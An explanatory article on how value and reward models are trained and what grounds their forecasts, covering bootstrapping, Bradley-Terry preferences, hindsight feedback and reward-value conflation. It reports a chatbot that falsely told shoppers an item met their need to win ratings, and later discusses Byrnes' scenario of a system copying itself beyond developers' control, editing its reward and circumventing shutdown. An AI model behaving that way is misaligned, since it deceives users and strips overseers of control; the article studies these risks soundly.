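# What supports a learned value model's predictions of outcomes it cannot check

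## What is a value model, and how does it learn from recorded outcomes?

A value model is a learned model that estimates how well an action or a situation will turn out. Examples include the part of many chess programs that rates a position, hospital software that estimates from earlier patients how likely a new patient is to survive an operation, and the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Sutton (1988) traces one of the main methods for training value models back to the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, and most scoring of chatbot answers uses a formula from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry.

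A value model learns from recorded outcomes, which are results that somebody observed and stored with the situation and action that came before them. People mostly want estimates for cases that have no recorded result, and some of those cases will never have one. The reliability of these estimates depends a good deal on how the model was trained.

### Situations, actions and returns

Most of the vocabulary for value models comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards how to act. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, uses the example of a driver going home from work who guesses at each stage how many minutes remain.

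The *situation*, or state, is everything the driver can take into account at a given moment: the place, the time, the rain. An *action* is one of the choices open there, say the highway or the back road. A *policy* is the rule by which the driver chooses. It may be as simple as "highway unless it rains", and it may involve chance, so textbooks write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. The *reward* is the number that arrives after each step. In this example it is the minutes spent on each leg, which makes it a cost, and the driver wants it small. The *return* is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode, here the time from that point to the front door:

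G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. For the commute γ is 1, since a minute of delay counts the same near home as near the office.

A *value function* gives the expected return. It comes in two forms:

V^π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s]

Q^π(s, a) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s, A_t = a]

V^π(s) is the expected return from situation s if the driver follows policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the driver first takes action a in s, whether or not π would select it, and then follows π. A driver choosing between the highway and the back road needs Q, because V gives a single number for the car park rather than one for each road.

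The superscript π shows that the value depends on the policy as well as the state. The figure of thirty-five minutes from the car park depends on how the person drives, so a colleague who always takes the back road has a different V at the same spot in the same rain.

The same holds for language models. When one works on a mathematics problem, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and an action is the next word or the next line of reasoning. Usually the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this setting without discounting, so the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the model will get the answer right if it continues in its usual way. The same half-finished solution has a higher value if a stronger model continues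 it.

A *reward model* scores a finished output or action, so its score, unlike a value function's, does not depend on what a policy does next. Developers train reward models on outcomes or on people's preferences.

### Training on observed returns

The most direct way to learn a value function is to wait for the end of each episode, compute the return that followed each situation, and move the estimate some of the way towards it:

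V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α [G_t − V(S_t)]

This is the Monte Carlo method, and α is the step size. When leaving the highway, the driver expected the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes, but it took 23 because the driver got stuck behind a slow truck on a road too narrow for passing. With α at one half, the estimate for that exit rises from 15 to 19 minutes. That is probably too large a change to make after one drive, so practitioners take small steps and use many drives.

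With a neural network in place of a table of estimates, the procedure becomes ordinary regression: adjust the network so as to make the average of (V(s) − G)² over the records as small as possible. Squared error has a property on which much of what follows depends. For any single guess c,

E[(G − c)²] = Var(G) + (E[G] − c)²

The first term is the spread of the returns, which does not depend on the guess c. The second is zero only when c equals the mean. So with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern, Monte Carlo training teaches the model to predict, for each situation, the average outcome of similar recorded cases under the policy that produced them.

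"Similar" here means similar in whatever the records contain. If the records omit rain, the estimate averages wet and dry evenings together and is accurate for neither. The average also reflects whatever the recorded driver did next, good or bad. If that driver never took the back road, there are no returns to average for it, but the network will still output a number for Q of the back road.

Many outcomes are yes or no, and for these developers often replace squared error with log loss (cross-entropy), which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. As with squared error, the best attainable output is the share of similar cases that ended in yes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a model that works this way, called an outcome reward model. Every token (word or word fragment) of a worked solution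 gets the final answer's label, correct or incorrect, and the network learns to predict that label at each token. If a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake, the mistaken steps are labelled correct too.

A single return is an unbiased but usually imprecise estimate of the value. With a language model, a developer can improve the estimate by restarting the model from the same half-finished solution as often as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues sample k continuations and use the fraction that are correct as the estimate. This estimate can take only k + 1 values, and its error is largest when the true success rate is near one half. With eight continuations, the standard deviation is about 18 percentage points at a true rate of 50% and about 8 at 95%.

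The unlimited-data result describes where training would end up, but real training can stop well short of that. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the value function (the "critic") in proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. They estimated the true value at many points within a response by repeatedly generating continuations from each point. Those values often jumped sharply from one reasoning step to the next, as one would expect when a model makes a mistake or finds the right idea, but the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat.

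Part of their explanation is simple algebra. All T positions in a response share one target R, the final result, and for predictions v_t with mean v̄,

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term grows as the predictions within a response vary more, so the loss on any single response is lowest when they don't vary. With unlimited responses, the conditional mean would still minimise the loss, but on the limited data developers have, this term can flatten the predictions. Flattening also occurs because neighbouring positions share nearly all their text and so produce nearly the same update many times over. Li and colleagues found the same flattening in a toy maze where they could compare predictions with the true values, and it got worse as the maze grew.

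### Training on the next estimate

Monte Carlo training needs the end of the story. The alternative, bootstrapping, uses the model's own estimate for the next situation as a stand-in for the rest of it. The justification is an identity known as the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′, r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV^π(s′)]

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to reward r and next situation s′. In words, the value of a situation equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over everything that might happen. A correct value function satisfies this everywhere, so a method can start with a wrong one and keep reducing the mismatch. The temporal-difference update does that one step at a time:

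V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α [R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)]

The only change from Monte Carlo is in the brackets, where R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) replaces the full return G_t. The table shows the error that each method would reduce, calculated from the driver's guesses in the commute example from *Temporal-Difference Learning*.

| Stage | Minutes elapsed | Predicted minutes to go | Actual minutes to go | Monte Carlo error | Bootstrapping error |
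|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | 43 | +13 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, rain starting | 5 | 35 | 38 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | 23 | +8 | +5 |
| Behind the truck | 30 | 10 | 13 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the interesting one, because the methods disagree about the *direction* of the correction. The drive from the car took 38 minutes against a forecast of 35, so Monte Carlo training raises the estimate. But the highway went well. By the exit, 15 minutes had gone and the driver expected another 15, a total of 30, so bootstrapping lowers the estimate and charges the truck to the stages where the truck was. (Nothing gets lost on the way. If the estimates stay fixed during the drive, the bootstrapping errors from any row downwards add up to the Monte Carlo error in that row: 10 − 5 + 5 + 3 + 0 = 13.)

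Bootstrapping can also update an estimate before the final outcome is known. Suppose that on another day the driver again expects a 30-minute trip, but after 25 minutes is stuck in a jam and expects to need another 25. The estimate made on leaving the office can move towards 50 minutes straight away. This is useful when results take years to arrive, though half of the 50 minutes is still a prediction.

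For a fixed policy, training a value model on its own later predictions converges to the true V^π, the same answer that Monte Carlo training reaches, if each situation has its own table entry and is visited endlessly, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The guarantee also requires the Markov property, which means that the description of the situation must include everything about the past that affects the future. Without this property, the two methods can settle on different values.

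### Eight episodes, two answers

A simple example from the same chapter of Sutton and Barto shows the disagreement using two situations, A and B, and eight recorded episodes. One episode began in A, moved to B with a reward of 0, and ended with a further reward of 0. The other seven began in B and ended at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

Both methods give B a value of 0.75, because B occurs in all eight episodes and six of them end with a 1.

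Monte Carlo training estimates V(A) from the returns that followed A. The only recorded return was 0, so V(A) = 0, which fits the record of A without error. Bootstrapping uses the fact that A led to B with no reward on the way in the only recorded case. After enough passes over the same eight records for the estimates to settle, this gives V(A) = 0 + V(B) = 0.75.

Both answers are calculated correctly from the same records, but only the second assumes that what happens after B does not depend on how B was reached. Under that assumption, the seven episodes that started in B are evidence about A, and it would be a mistake to ignore them and rely on a single unlucky case. Without the assumption, they may have no bearing on A.

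For example, B could be a hospital ward where three in four patients recover, and A could be patients who reach that ward by transfer from another hospital. The one transferred patient on file died. If transfer has no bearing on recovery, 0.75 is the sensible forecast for the next transferred patient. If hospitals tend to transfer patients who are sicker than their charts show, 0.75 is too high, perhaps far too high. The eight records can't settle which is true. A patient with a 75% chance of recovery dies one time in four, so one death is hardly evidence against the assumption that transfer has no bearing on recovery.

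More records would help show whether the route into B matters. If each transferred patient had a 75% chance of surviving, the chance that ten out of ten would die is about one in a million (0.25 to the tenth power). But more records alone don't make the two methods agree. If every episode were repeated a million times, Monte Carlo training would still give A the value 0. Bootstrapping would still give it 0.75, despite overwhelming evidence that the route into B matters. The remedy in that case is to treat "B after a transfer" and "B directly" as separate situations.

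When the assumption does hold, bootstrapping learns more from the same data. Sutton claimed in 1988 that temporal-difference methods converge faster and predict better than conventional methods, and the textbook supports this with a small random walk in which independence holds by construction. The improvement comes from using the outcomes of cases that merely passed through the same later situation to make predictions for cases that have few outcomes of their own. This makes bootstrapping both attractive and risky for someone who wants a forecast where outcomes are missing.

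### Training on preferences

For much of what a chatbot writes, no return exists to regress on. Nobody can read off a number for how good a condolence letter is. People can compare two letters, though, and the Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It gives each item i a hidden score r_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

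Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To train a reward model, a developer collects prompts x with two answers each, has a judge choose one answer (y_c) and reject the other (y_r), and adjusts a network r so as to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

on average over the pairs. Each judgment pushes the score of the chosen answer up relative to that of the rejected one, and the push weakens as the lead grows. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts the aim in terms of frequencies: training shifts the predicted win probabilities until they line up with the win rates in the data.

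With unlimited comparisons, and judges whose choices really follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' scores converges to the log-odds that a judge prefers the first to the second. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability the same, which is why statisticians usually impose a constraint before estimating the scores, as Wu (2022) explains in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. For a chatbot, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a tax answer therefore does not establish that the poem is the better piece of work.

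The difference in scores also measures agreement among judges, which is not the same as the size of the improvement. Suppose 95% of judges prefer a letter without a typo to the same letter with one. That is a score difference of about 2.9. Suppose 55% prefer a correct medical answer to a fluent wrong one, because the error is hard to spot. That is a difference of 0.2. The medical answer matters far more, and its score lead is about a fifteenth as large. (Whether a judge's choice records an outcome at all, or only a forecast of one, is a further difficulty.)

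The formula also restricts how preferences combine. If judges prefer the first answer to the second three times in four, and the second to the third three times in four, the model must predict that they prefer the first to the third nine times in ten. It cannot represent circular preferences, where judges prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In that case, training finds the closest fit in log loss, which may not be useful.

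"Unlimited data" is hard to define here. In a chess league, each player plays many games and is rated on their own results. But a chatbot's answer may appear in only one comparison, so its score depends on what the network has learned from other answers to other prompts. The guarantees for preference training are more limited than those for averaging returns. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys theory for the case where the number of items and the number of comparisons grow together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that existing results on neural-network regression do not apply directly, because one network has to score both answers in every pair.

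A reward model trained this way gives a meaningful score only at the end of an answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested standard reward models built on seven base models. They picked the preferred answer of a pair 84% to 94% of the time when they scored the full text, but only 48% to 60% of the time when they scored at the halfway point, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

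Nikulkov then added two terms to the loss. One pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, as Monte Carlo training does. The other pulls it towards the score one token later, as bootstrapping does. This turned the reward model into roughly a value function. Its accuracy halfway through an answer rose to between 58% and 89%, depending on the base model, and its accuracy on full answers barely changed.

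Preference data contain no true reward, so the intermediate scores were trained to predict the model's own final score. A score given halfway through an answer is therefore a forecast of the model's final rating, averaged over the continuations in the training data. If that rating is wrong, even an accurate forecast of it will be wrong about the answer's quality. Nikulkov also found that the intermediate scores only approximated conditional averages, with the error shrinking as the model saw more of the answer.

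### Calibration and ranking

There are two quite different things one might want from a value model, and it is possible to have either without the other.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of many cases a 60% chance of turning out well, about 60% of them do. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the case that went better. Nikulkov's percentages measure ranking accuracy.

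In a group of 100 patients, 60 recover. A model that gives every patient a 60% chance of recovery is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat first because it gives them all the same number. Another model gives 90% to each patient who recovers and 80% to each who does not. It ranks the patients perfectly but is badly calibrated, because its forecasts are far too high for the 40 who do not recover and somewhat too low for the 60 who do.

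The constant forecast is useless for choosing between options, but it has a lower mean squared error, the usual training loss, than the model with the perfect ranking (0.24 versus 0.262). A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a model can help anyone choose.

Whether a model needs to be calibrated or only to rank outcomes correctly depends on the decision. Ranking is enough to pick the better of two treatments for one patient, but deciding whether either treatment is worth its side effects, or how many beds to keep free, requires calibrated predictions. Bradley-Terry training aims at ranking. At best, its probabilities match how often judges prefer one answer to another, which doesn't establish how often an answer is correct.

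Ranking accuracy can also mislead when it is measured on pairs of answers to different questions. A model that has learned only to recognise easy questions will score answers to easy questions above answers to hard ones. This gives it good ranking accuracy on a mixed set, because easy questions are answered correctly more often, but it cannot tell which of two answers to the *same* question is better. Choosing an action requires accurate ranking among the actions available in one situation, and accuracy pooled over many situations can be high even when that ranking is poor.

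The flat critics that Li and colleagues studied show something close to this. As training went on, the standard critic got better at separating responses that ended right from those that ended wrong, but its predictions varied less *within* each response. A training algorithm needs that variation to credit good steps and penalise bad ones, and a single accuracy figure would not have shown that it was shrinking. When the researchers applied the loss at only a few well-separated points per response, both the separation and the within-response variation improved. The error relative to the values from repeated continuations fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

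### Outcomes that nobody can look up

Measuring calibration or ranking accuracy requires outcomes to compare with the predictions. An outcome is uncheckable when this comparison is impossible, which happens for three reasons.

*The action was not taken.* The driver took the highway, so nobody will ever know how long the back road would have taken that Friday. Trying the back road next week may be informative, but the traffic will be different. Similarly, a hospital that operated on a patient does not learn how that patient would have done without surgery.

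*The result is not yet known.* The driver is still in the jam, or a patient has left hospital and we want to know whether she will be alive in ten years. Waiting solves this problem completely, but the decision often can't wait.

*Nobody is able to judge.* The driver gets home and wonders whether taking a job so far away was a good choice for the family. The events have all happened and anyone can inspect them, but no one can say with authority how to score them. The same is true of a proof too long and strange for any mathematician to follow. In such cases, waiting helps only if someone becomes better able to judge.

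An outcome can be uncheckable for more than one of these reasons. All of them apply when a government has rejected a policy whose effects would have been decades away and whose merits people would still dispute.

Which outcomes can be checked also depends on the setting. A hospital cannot return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment. Language models are unusual in that a developer can restore a situation exactly, by feeding in the same half-finished solution, and sample a different next step as many times as needed. Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both rely on this, and it makes untried actions checkable when a mathematics problem has a known answer.

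A *ground* is an assumption or test that gives a reason to expect a prediction to be right when its outcome cannot be observed. For a patient who did not have surgery, a ground might be that the records include many comparable patients who also did not have it (coverage), and that nothing outside the records influenced both the choice of treatment and the recovery (the absence of confounding). In the eight episodes, the ground for valuing A at 0.75 is the assumption that the route into B makes no difference.

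A claim that has passed a test has more support than an assumption. The claim about B is an assumption until someone checks it. Following twenty more transferred patients through the ward would test it, because the results could show that it is false. Some assumptions can't be checked this way, so the case for them has to rest on knowledge of how the records came about, for instance on what information the doctors had when they arranged the transfers.

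A good fit to the training records is not enough to support a model's predictions. In the eight episodes, the Monte Carlo answer for A fits its one record perfectly, but it would be wrong for later patients if transfer is just paperwork, because three out of four of them will recover.

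## Does the training label record an outcome or a forecast of it?

Squared error and log loss both pull a value model's predictions towards the average label of similar cases. A model trained on recorded driving times therefore learns to predict driving times, while one trained on guesses a passenger made in the car park learns to predict those guesses, and more data only makes it better at that.

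Let G be the outcome and F a rater's forecast of it. A model trained on F approaches E[F | s, a], so its error as a prediction of the outcome approaches

E[F | s, a] − E[G | s, a]

The model learns the raters' average bias in a given kind of case. If one rater is too optimistic and another too pessimistic, their mistakes cancel, but a mistake that most raters share stays in the model however many raters the developer hires.

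Preferences between chatbot answers are often forecasts of this kind. Someone who asks which television has an 8K screen and gets a clear, friendly reply will probably rate it highly on the spot. They give that rating before the television arrives, when they can't yet tell whether the reply was good. A reward model fitted to such ratings, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss, learns which replies people *expect* to serve them better. For some requests, the reaction is the outcome, as when someone asks for a joke and laughs at it.

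### Prejudgement and grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton use "human prejudgement" for ratings that people give without seeing the consequences of an action. They contrast these with *grounded* rewards, signals that come from the environment after the system has acted. Their examples include resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and measured carbon dioxide levels for a system meant to reduce global warming.

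People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty has supplied one, because the report comes after the consequence. An expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is also giving a human opinion, but it is a prejudgment because no one has eaten the cake yet.

Silver and Sutton object to prejudgement mainly because it limits how good a system can become. If raters don't appreciate a new strategy, they mark it down, and the system learns to avoid it. In the formula above, this is a negative bias on good but unfamiliar ideas. A positive bias instead teaches the system to prefer actions that look better than they are.

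A grounded signal such as heart rate is a poor goal on its own, because nobody wants to lower it regardless of the consequences. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single number as the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would maximise this reward, and the network would adjust how it combines the signals to maximise the satisfaction that users report.

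They expect a small amount of human data to steer a large amount of independent learning in this way. If a system began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, but concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

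Under this proposal, it still matters when the user gives the feedback. A satisfaction report records an outcome if the user gives it after six months of exercise, but it is a forecast if they give it at the end of a pleasant conversation about exercise.

### Ratings before and after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how far apart those two kinds of report can be. (RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.) Their definitions start from the user's internal state z after a conversation, which includes whatever the chatbot led the user to believe. Let s be the true state of the world, such as the features the televisions really have, and let EU(s, z) be the utility the user can expect if the world is s and the user acts on z. In slightly simplified notation, the *foresight value* averages over the user's own beliefs b:

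V_foresight(z) = E_{s ~ b(· | z)} [EU(s, z)]

The *hindsight value* averages over the beliefs P of a world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens in the world:

V_hindsight(z) = E_{s ~ P} [EU(s, z)]

The foresight and hindsight values both contain z inside the brackets, because the user acts on what the chatbot said. In the foresight value, z also sets the probabilities, so a chatbot can raise that value just by convincing the user that a television has an 8K screen. It can't raise the hindsight value this way as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

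The experiments covered online shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. The chatbot could see a table describing three options, but the simulated customer, who had one firm requirement, could not. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and also simulated what happened after the purchase. Buying nothing gave a utility of 0, and buying something that failed the requirement gave −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

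For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons. Some chatbots learned from preferences the simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and others from preferences it gave after finding out whether the chosen item met the requirement.

In the shopping task, the smaller model, Llama-2-7B, trained with proximal policy optimization on immediate feedback, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' average utility was −0.71, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

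One conversation shows how this happened. A customer needed a television that could play 3D films. Two of the three televisions could, and the table did not specify whether the third could. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback replied that all three could and that the third was the cheapest, at $953, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight replied that the third television's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended the cheaper of the other two, at $1,475.

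Liang and colleagues then ran the shopping task with 200 people. Each person used one of two chatbots and rated it. Those who had bought an item then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and the buyers chose whether to keep the item.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
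| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is worrying because a company that compared these chatbots by asking customers how the conversation went would have found no real difference between them. The first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, though it did among those who used the other chatbot.

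A purchase like this reveals its result quickly, and the mathematics in the same paper indicates how much that helps. If an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the remaining error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible at any step. As a share of the largest difference that could exist between two policies, this is γ^(N+1). With daily steps and a discount factor of 0.999, a month of hindsight leaves the bound at 97% of that difference, and three years leave it at about 33%. Advice about diet or careers would need long hindsight before the bound promised much.

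### What simulated hindsight cannot show

In the shopping task, the researchers already had a table showing whether a television had an 8K screen. No such table exists for dietary advice, so a simulated outcome is itself a forecast. The forecast now comes from a world model instead of the rater, and the world model's mistakes carry over into the label.

Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes do less harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the user and the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. This holds for the wording of an answer, but the mistakes can still depend on what the chatbot *recommends*. If the world model overlooks a food supplement's side effects, training will favour chatbots that recommend the supplement, however honestly they describe it. When the researchers simulated outcomes with a weaker world model, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model,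 utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. That is encouraging for tasks where the result is easy to state, but it is weak evidence about a world model that systematically overlooks certain effects.

Hindsight also covers only the option the customer chose. In a failure case from the same paper, a $950 dishwasher and a $770 one both had the adjustable racks the customer required. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 machine had them. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. The utility by the paper's measure was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer would not learn about the cheaper machine from the purchase. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to partial hindsight, which leaves out the items the customer didn't buy.

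Most of the results depend on the simulated customer, so it needs supporting evidence too. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model's preference in all ten. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the majority agreed with the model in only 74% of such scenarios, ten matches out of ten would still occur about one time in twenty.

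### What a choice between two clips measures

Developers can also leave the rater's expectations in the label and estimate them separately, rather than try to remove them with hindsight. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study raters who watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. Developers usually assume that the choice reflects the *partial return*, the reward earned within each clip.

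Suppose a robot is looking for treasure and each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A it takes one step away from the treasure, and in clip B it takes two steps towards it. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so if people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, as is usually assumed, they will prefer A. Most people would surely prefer B, because they think about what happens after the clip ends. Someone with the same goal might sensibly prefer A if they believed that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

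Marklund and Van Roy compare three formulas for the score a rater gives to a clip that ends in situation s_T:

- partial return: Σ r(s_t, a_t)
- cumulative advantage: Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)], which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available
- bootstrapped return: Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T), which adds the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come

The V in the last formula may be badly wrong. The question is whether a learner can recover a reward function that matches what the rater wants, given unlimited choices. For the middle row of the table, we assume the learner knows how the environment really works.

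| What the rater's choices reflect | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The last column does at least as well as the others in every row. Assuming bootstrapped return does no harm when raters ignore the future, because the learner can set V to zero everywhere. When raters do think ahead, clips that end in the same situation are especially useful, because their V(s_T) terms cancel and the choice between them depends only on reward.

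The proof requires two assumptions. First, a reward function can express what the person wants from whole futures. Second, the person's choices between clips match their preferences between the futures they imagine following those clips. They must imagine these futures using one fixed set of beliefs about how the world works, though those beliefs may be false.

In a test on a five-by-five grid, two simulated people shared a goal, but one wrongly believed that the edges joined up. The method recovered the same reward function from both. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons. Both simulated people chose according to the bootstrapped formula, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption is true. As evidence that real people think ahead, Marklund and Van Roy cite 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which reward functions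 learned under the partial-return assumption ended up expressing anticipated reward.

This remedy is hard to apply to chatbots. Two different answers to a medical question, for example, usually leave the patient believing different things, so few pairs of answers end in the same situation. A preference between two answers then reflects the sum of each answer's merits and expected effects, which are hard to separate.

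### A reward for packing

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that mixing up reward and expected reward can go very wrong, even though it gives a system credit for heading towards promising situations. In the paper's first example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she enjoys them or because she wants to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that can't tell the difference will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

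They define conflation as a learned reward r̂ that, after shifting and rescaling, equals

(1 − β) r + β V\*

where V\* is the value function of the best policy, and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. Their example has three situations. One has a reward of 0, and a person spends most of their time there. The next has a reward of −1 and leads to the last, which has a large reward M and then returns the person to the start.

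Suppose a chance to travel comes up on 1% of ordinary days, and taking it means one day of packing and then one day of holiday. Ordinary days have a reward of 0, packing −1 and the holiday 103. An average cycle then lasts 102 days, 100 of them ordinary, and its total reward is 103 − 1 = 102. That is an average of 1 per day, and no policy has a higher average.

A day's value here is the total reward from that day onwards, minus the average of 1 per day. If an ordinary day has a value of 0, the holiday has a value of 103 − 1 = 102, and the packing day before it has a value of −1 − 1 + 102 = 100. Packing is unpleasant, but its value is nearly as high as the holiday's because the holiday comes next.

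Mixing 3% of value into the reward raises the learned reward for packing to 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 100 = 2.03 and barely changes the holiday's, which becomes 102.97. A system that packs and then travels earns an average learned reward of (2.03 + 102.97) / 102, or about 1.03 per day, while one that packs every day and never leaves earns 2.03. Training therefore favours endless packing, which has a true reward of −1 per day, the worst possible result. With these numbers, training starts to favour endless packing at a β of about 2%.

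A value function already adds up future rewards, so if each reward also includes expected future benefits, the sum counts the same benefit many times. For example, the system would count the benefit of a holiday again on each day spent packing for it.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, this failure occurs once M is large enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is small enough. They also show that conflation can arise when raters compare single steps from the same starting point and choose by bootstrapped return, while the learner assumes partial return. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the rater's value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation; longer clips give a mixture.

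They name two conditions that make an environment sensitive to the problem:

1. Some situations offer high reward, but the system cannot visit them often.
2. Some situations have high value and allow frequent visits, but their own reward is well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-situation example. The researchers expect the problem to arise more widely but leave a general proof to future work. They also warn that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

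### When the correction comes after the action

Grounded rewards would avoid some of this, because a heart-rate monitor records a measurement, not a forecast. But a system deciding what to do next can still rely only on a forecast. Steven Byrnes (2025) raises this objection to Silver and Sutton's proposal in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

*The technical alignment problem*, a chapter in a series on brain-like AI, separates two ways a system that learns a value function from reward can go wrong. In *specification gaming*, the reward function rewards something the designer didn't want. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, for example, the system could score well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. In *goal misgeneralization*, the learned value function disagrees with the reward function, which can happen even if the reward function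 is fine. According to the chapter, avoiding this second failure requires the value function's estimate of a plan to agree with the reward the plan eventually gets.

A plan earns no reward until the system carries it out, so the system has to use its value function to choose among plans. Training brings that function close to the true reward for the kinds of things the system has already tried, but an inventive plan is unlike those. Once the system carries out the plan, the real reward corrects the estimate for next time. Byrnes argues that for some plans this correction comes too late. His examples are the system copying itself to computers outside its developers' control and editing its own reward function.

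He illustrates the disagreement with people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but they refuse it because their learned values count against it. Since they never take the drug, they never receive the reward that could change those values. This is good for them, but it means that a designer who relies on reward to correct a system's values can't do so in a case like this.

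User feedback, the safeguard that Silver and Sutton propose, also comes after the action. If a health assistant recommends a gym that the user hates, the user complains and the next recommendation improves. In their paperclip example, people can also object in time to change the reward, because the harm builds up slowly. Byrnes considers a system that plans well enough to treat its programmers' habit of switching off misbehaving systems as an obstacle to get around. People might be unable to correct such a system after the first bad outcome.

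Silver and Sutton describe how the system could use a world model to predict how a recommendation would change the user's heart rate, sleep and reward, and keep correcting that model as results came in. The system could then check a plan before acting on it, but the predicted reward is also a learned forecast, and it has the least support for plans unlike any the system has tried.

Neither side has proved its case. Silver and Sutton offer a sketch without experiments to support it, and they don't show that users would notice trouble in time. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study did not notice until they learned what they had bought. Byrnes accepts that retraining a system whenever it misbehaves works today, but he predicts that it will fail once systems become good enough at planning. He argues from examples and an analogy with the human brain, and doesn't measure how often a value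 function misjudges a new plan or how many of those mistakes would be irreversible. A developer would need to estimate both to decide which plans a system may carry out without an independent check.

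## How accurate are value models where the outcome can be checked?

Nobody has a general figure for how often a value function misjudges a new plan. But when a language model works on problems with known answers, researchers can measure something close to it by restarting the model from any point and checking whether it reaches the right answer.

A researcher stops the policy partway through a solution and notes the value model's predicted chance of success, say 0.60. The researcher then has the same policy complete the unfinished text 256 times. If 64 completions reach the right answer, the policy's chance of success from that point is about 0.25, so the prediction was about 0.35 too high. The share of successes is an estimate, but with 256 completions its standard deviation is at most about 0.03, so sampling noise can't explain a gap that large.

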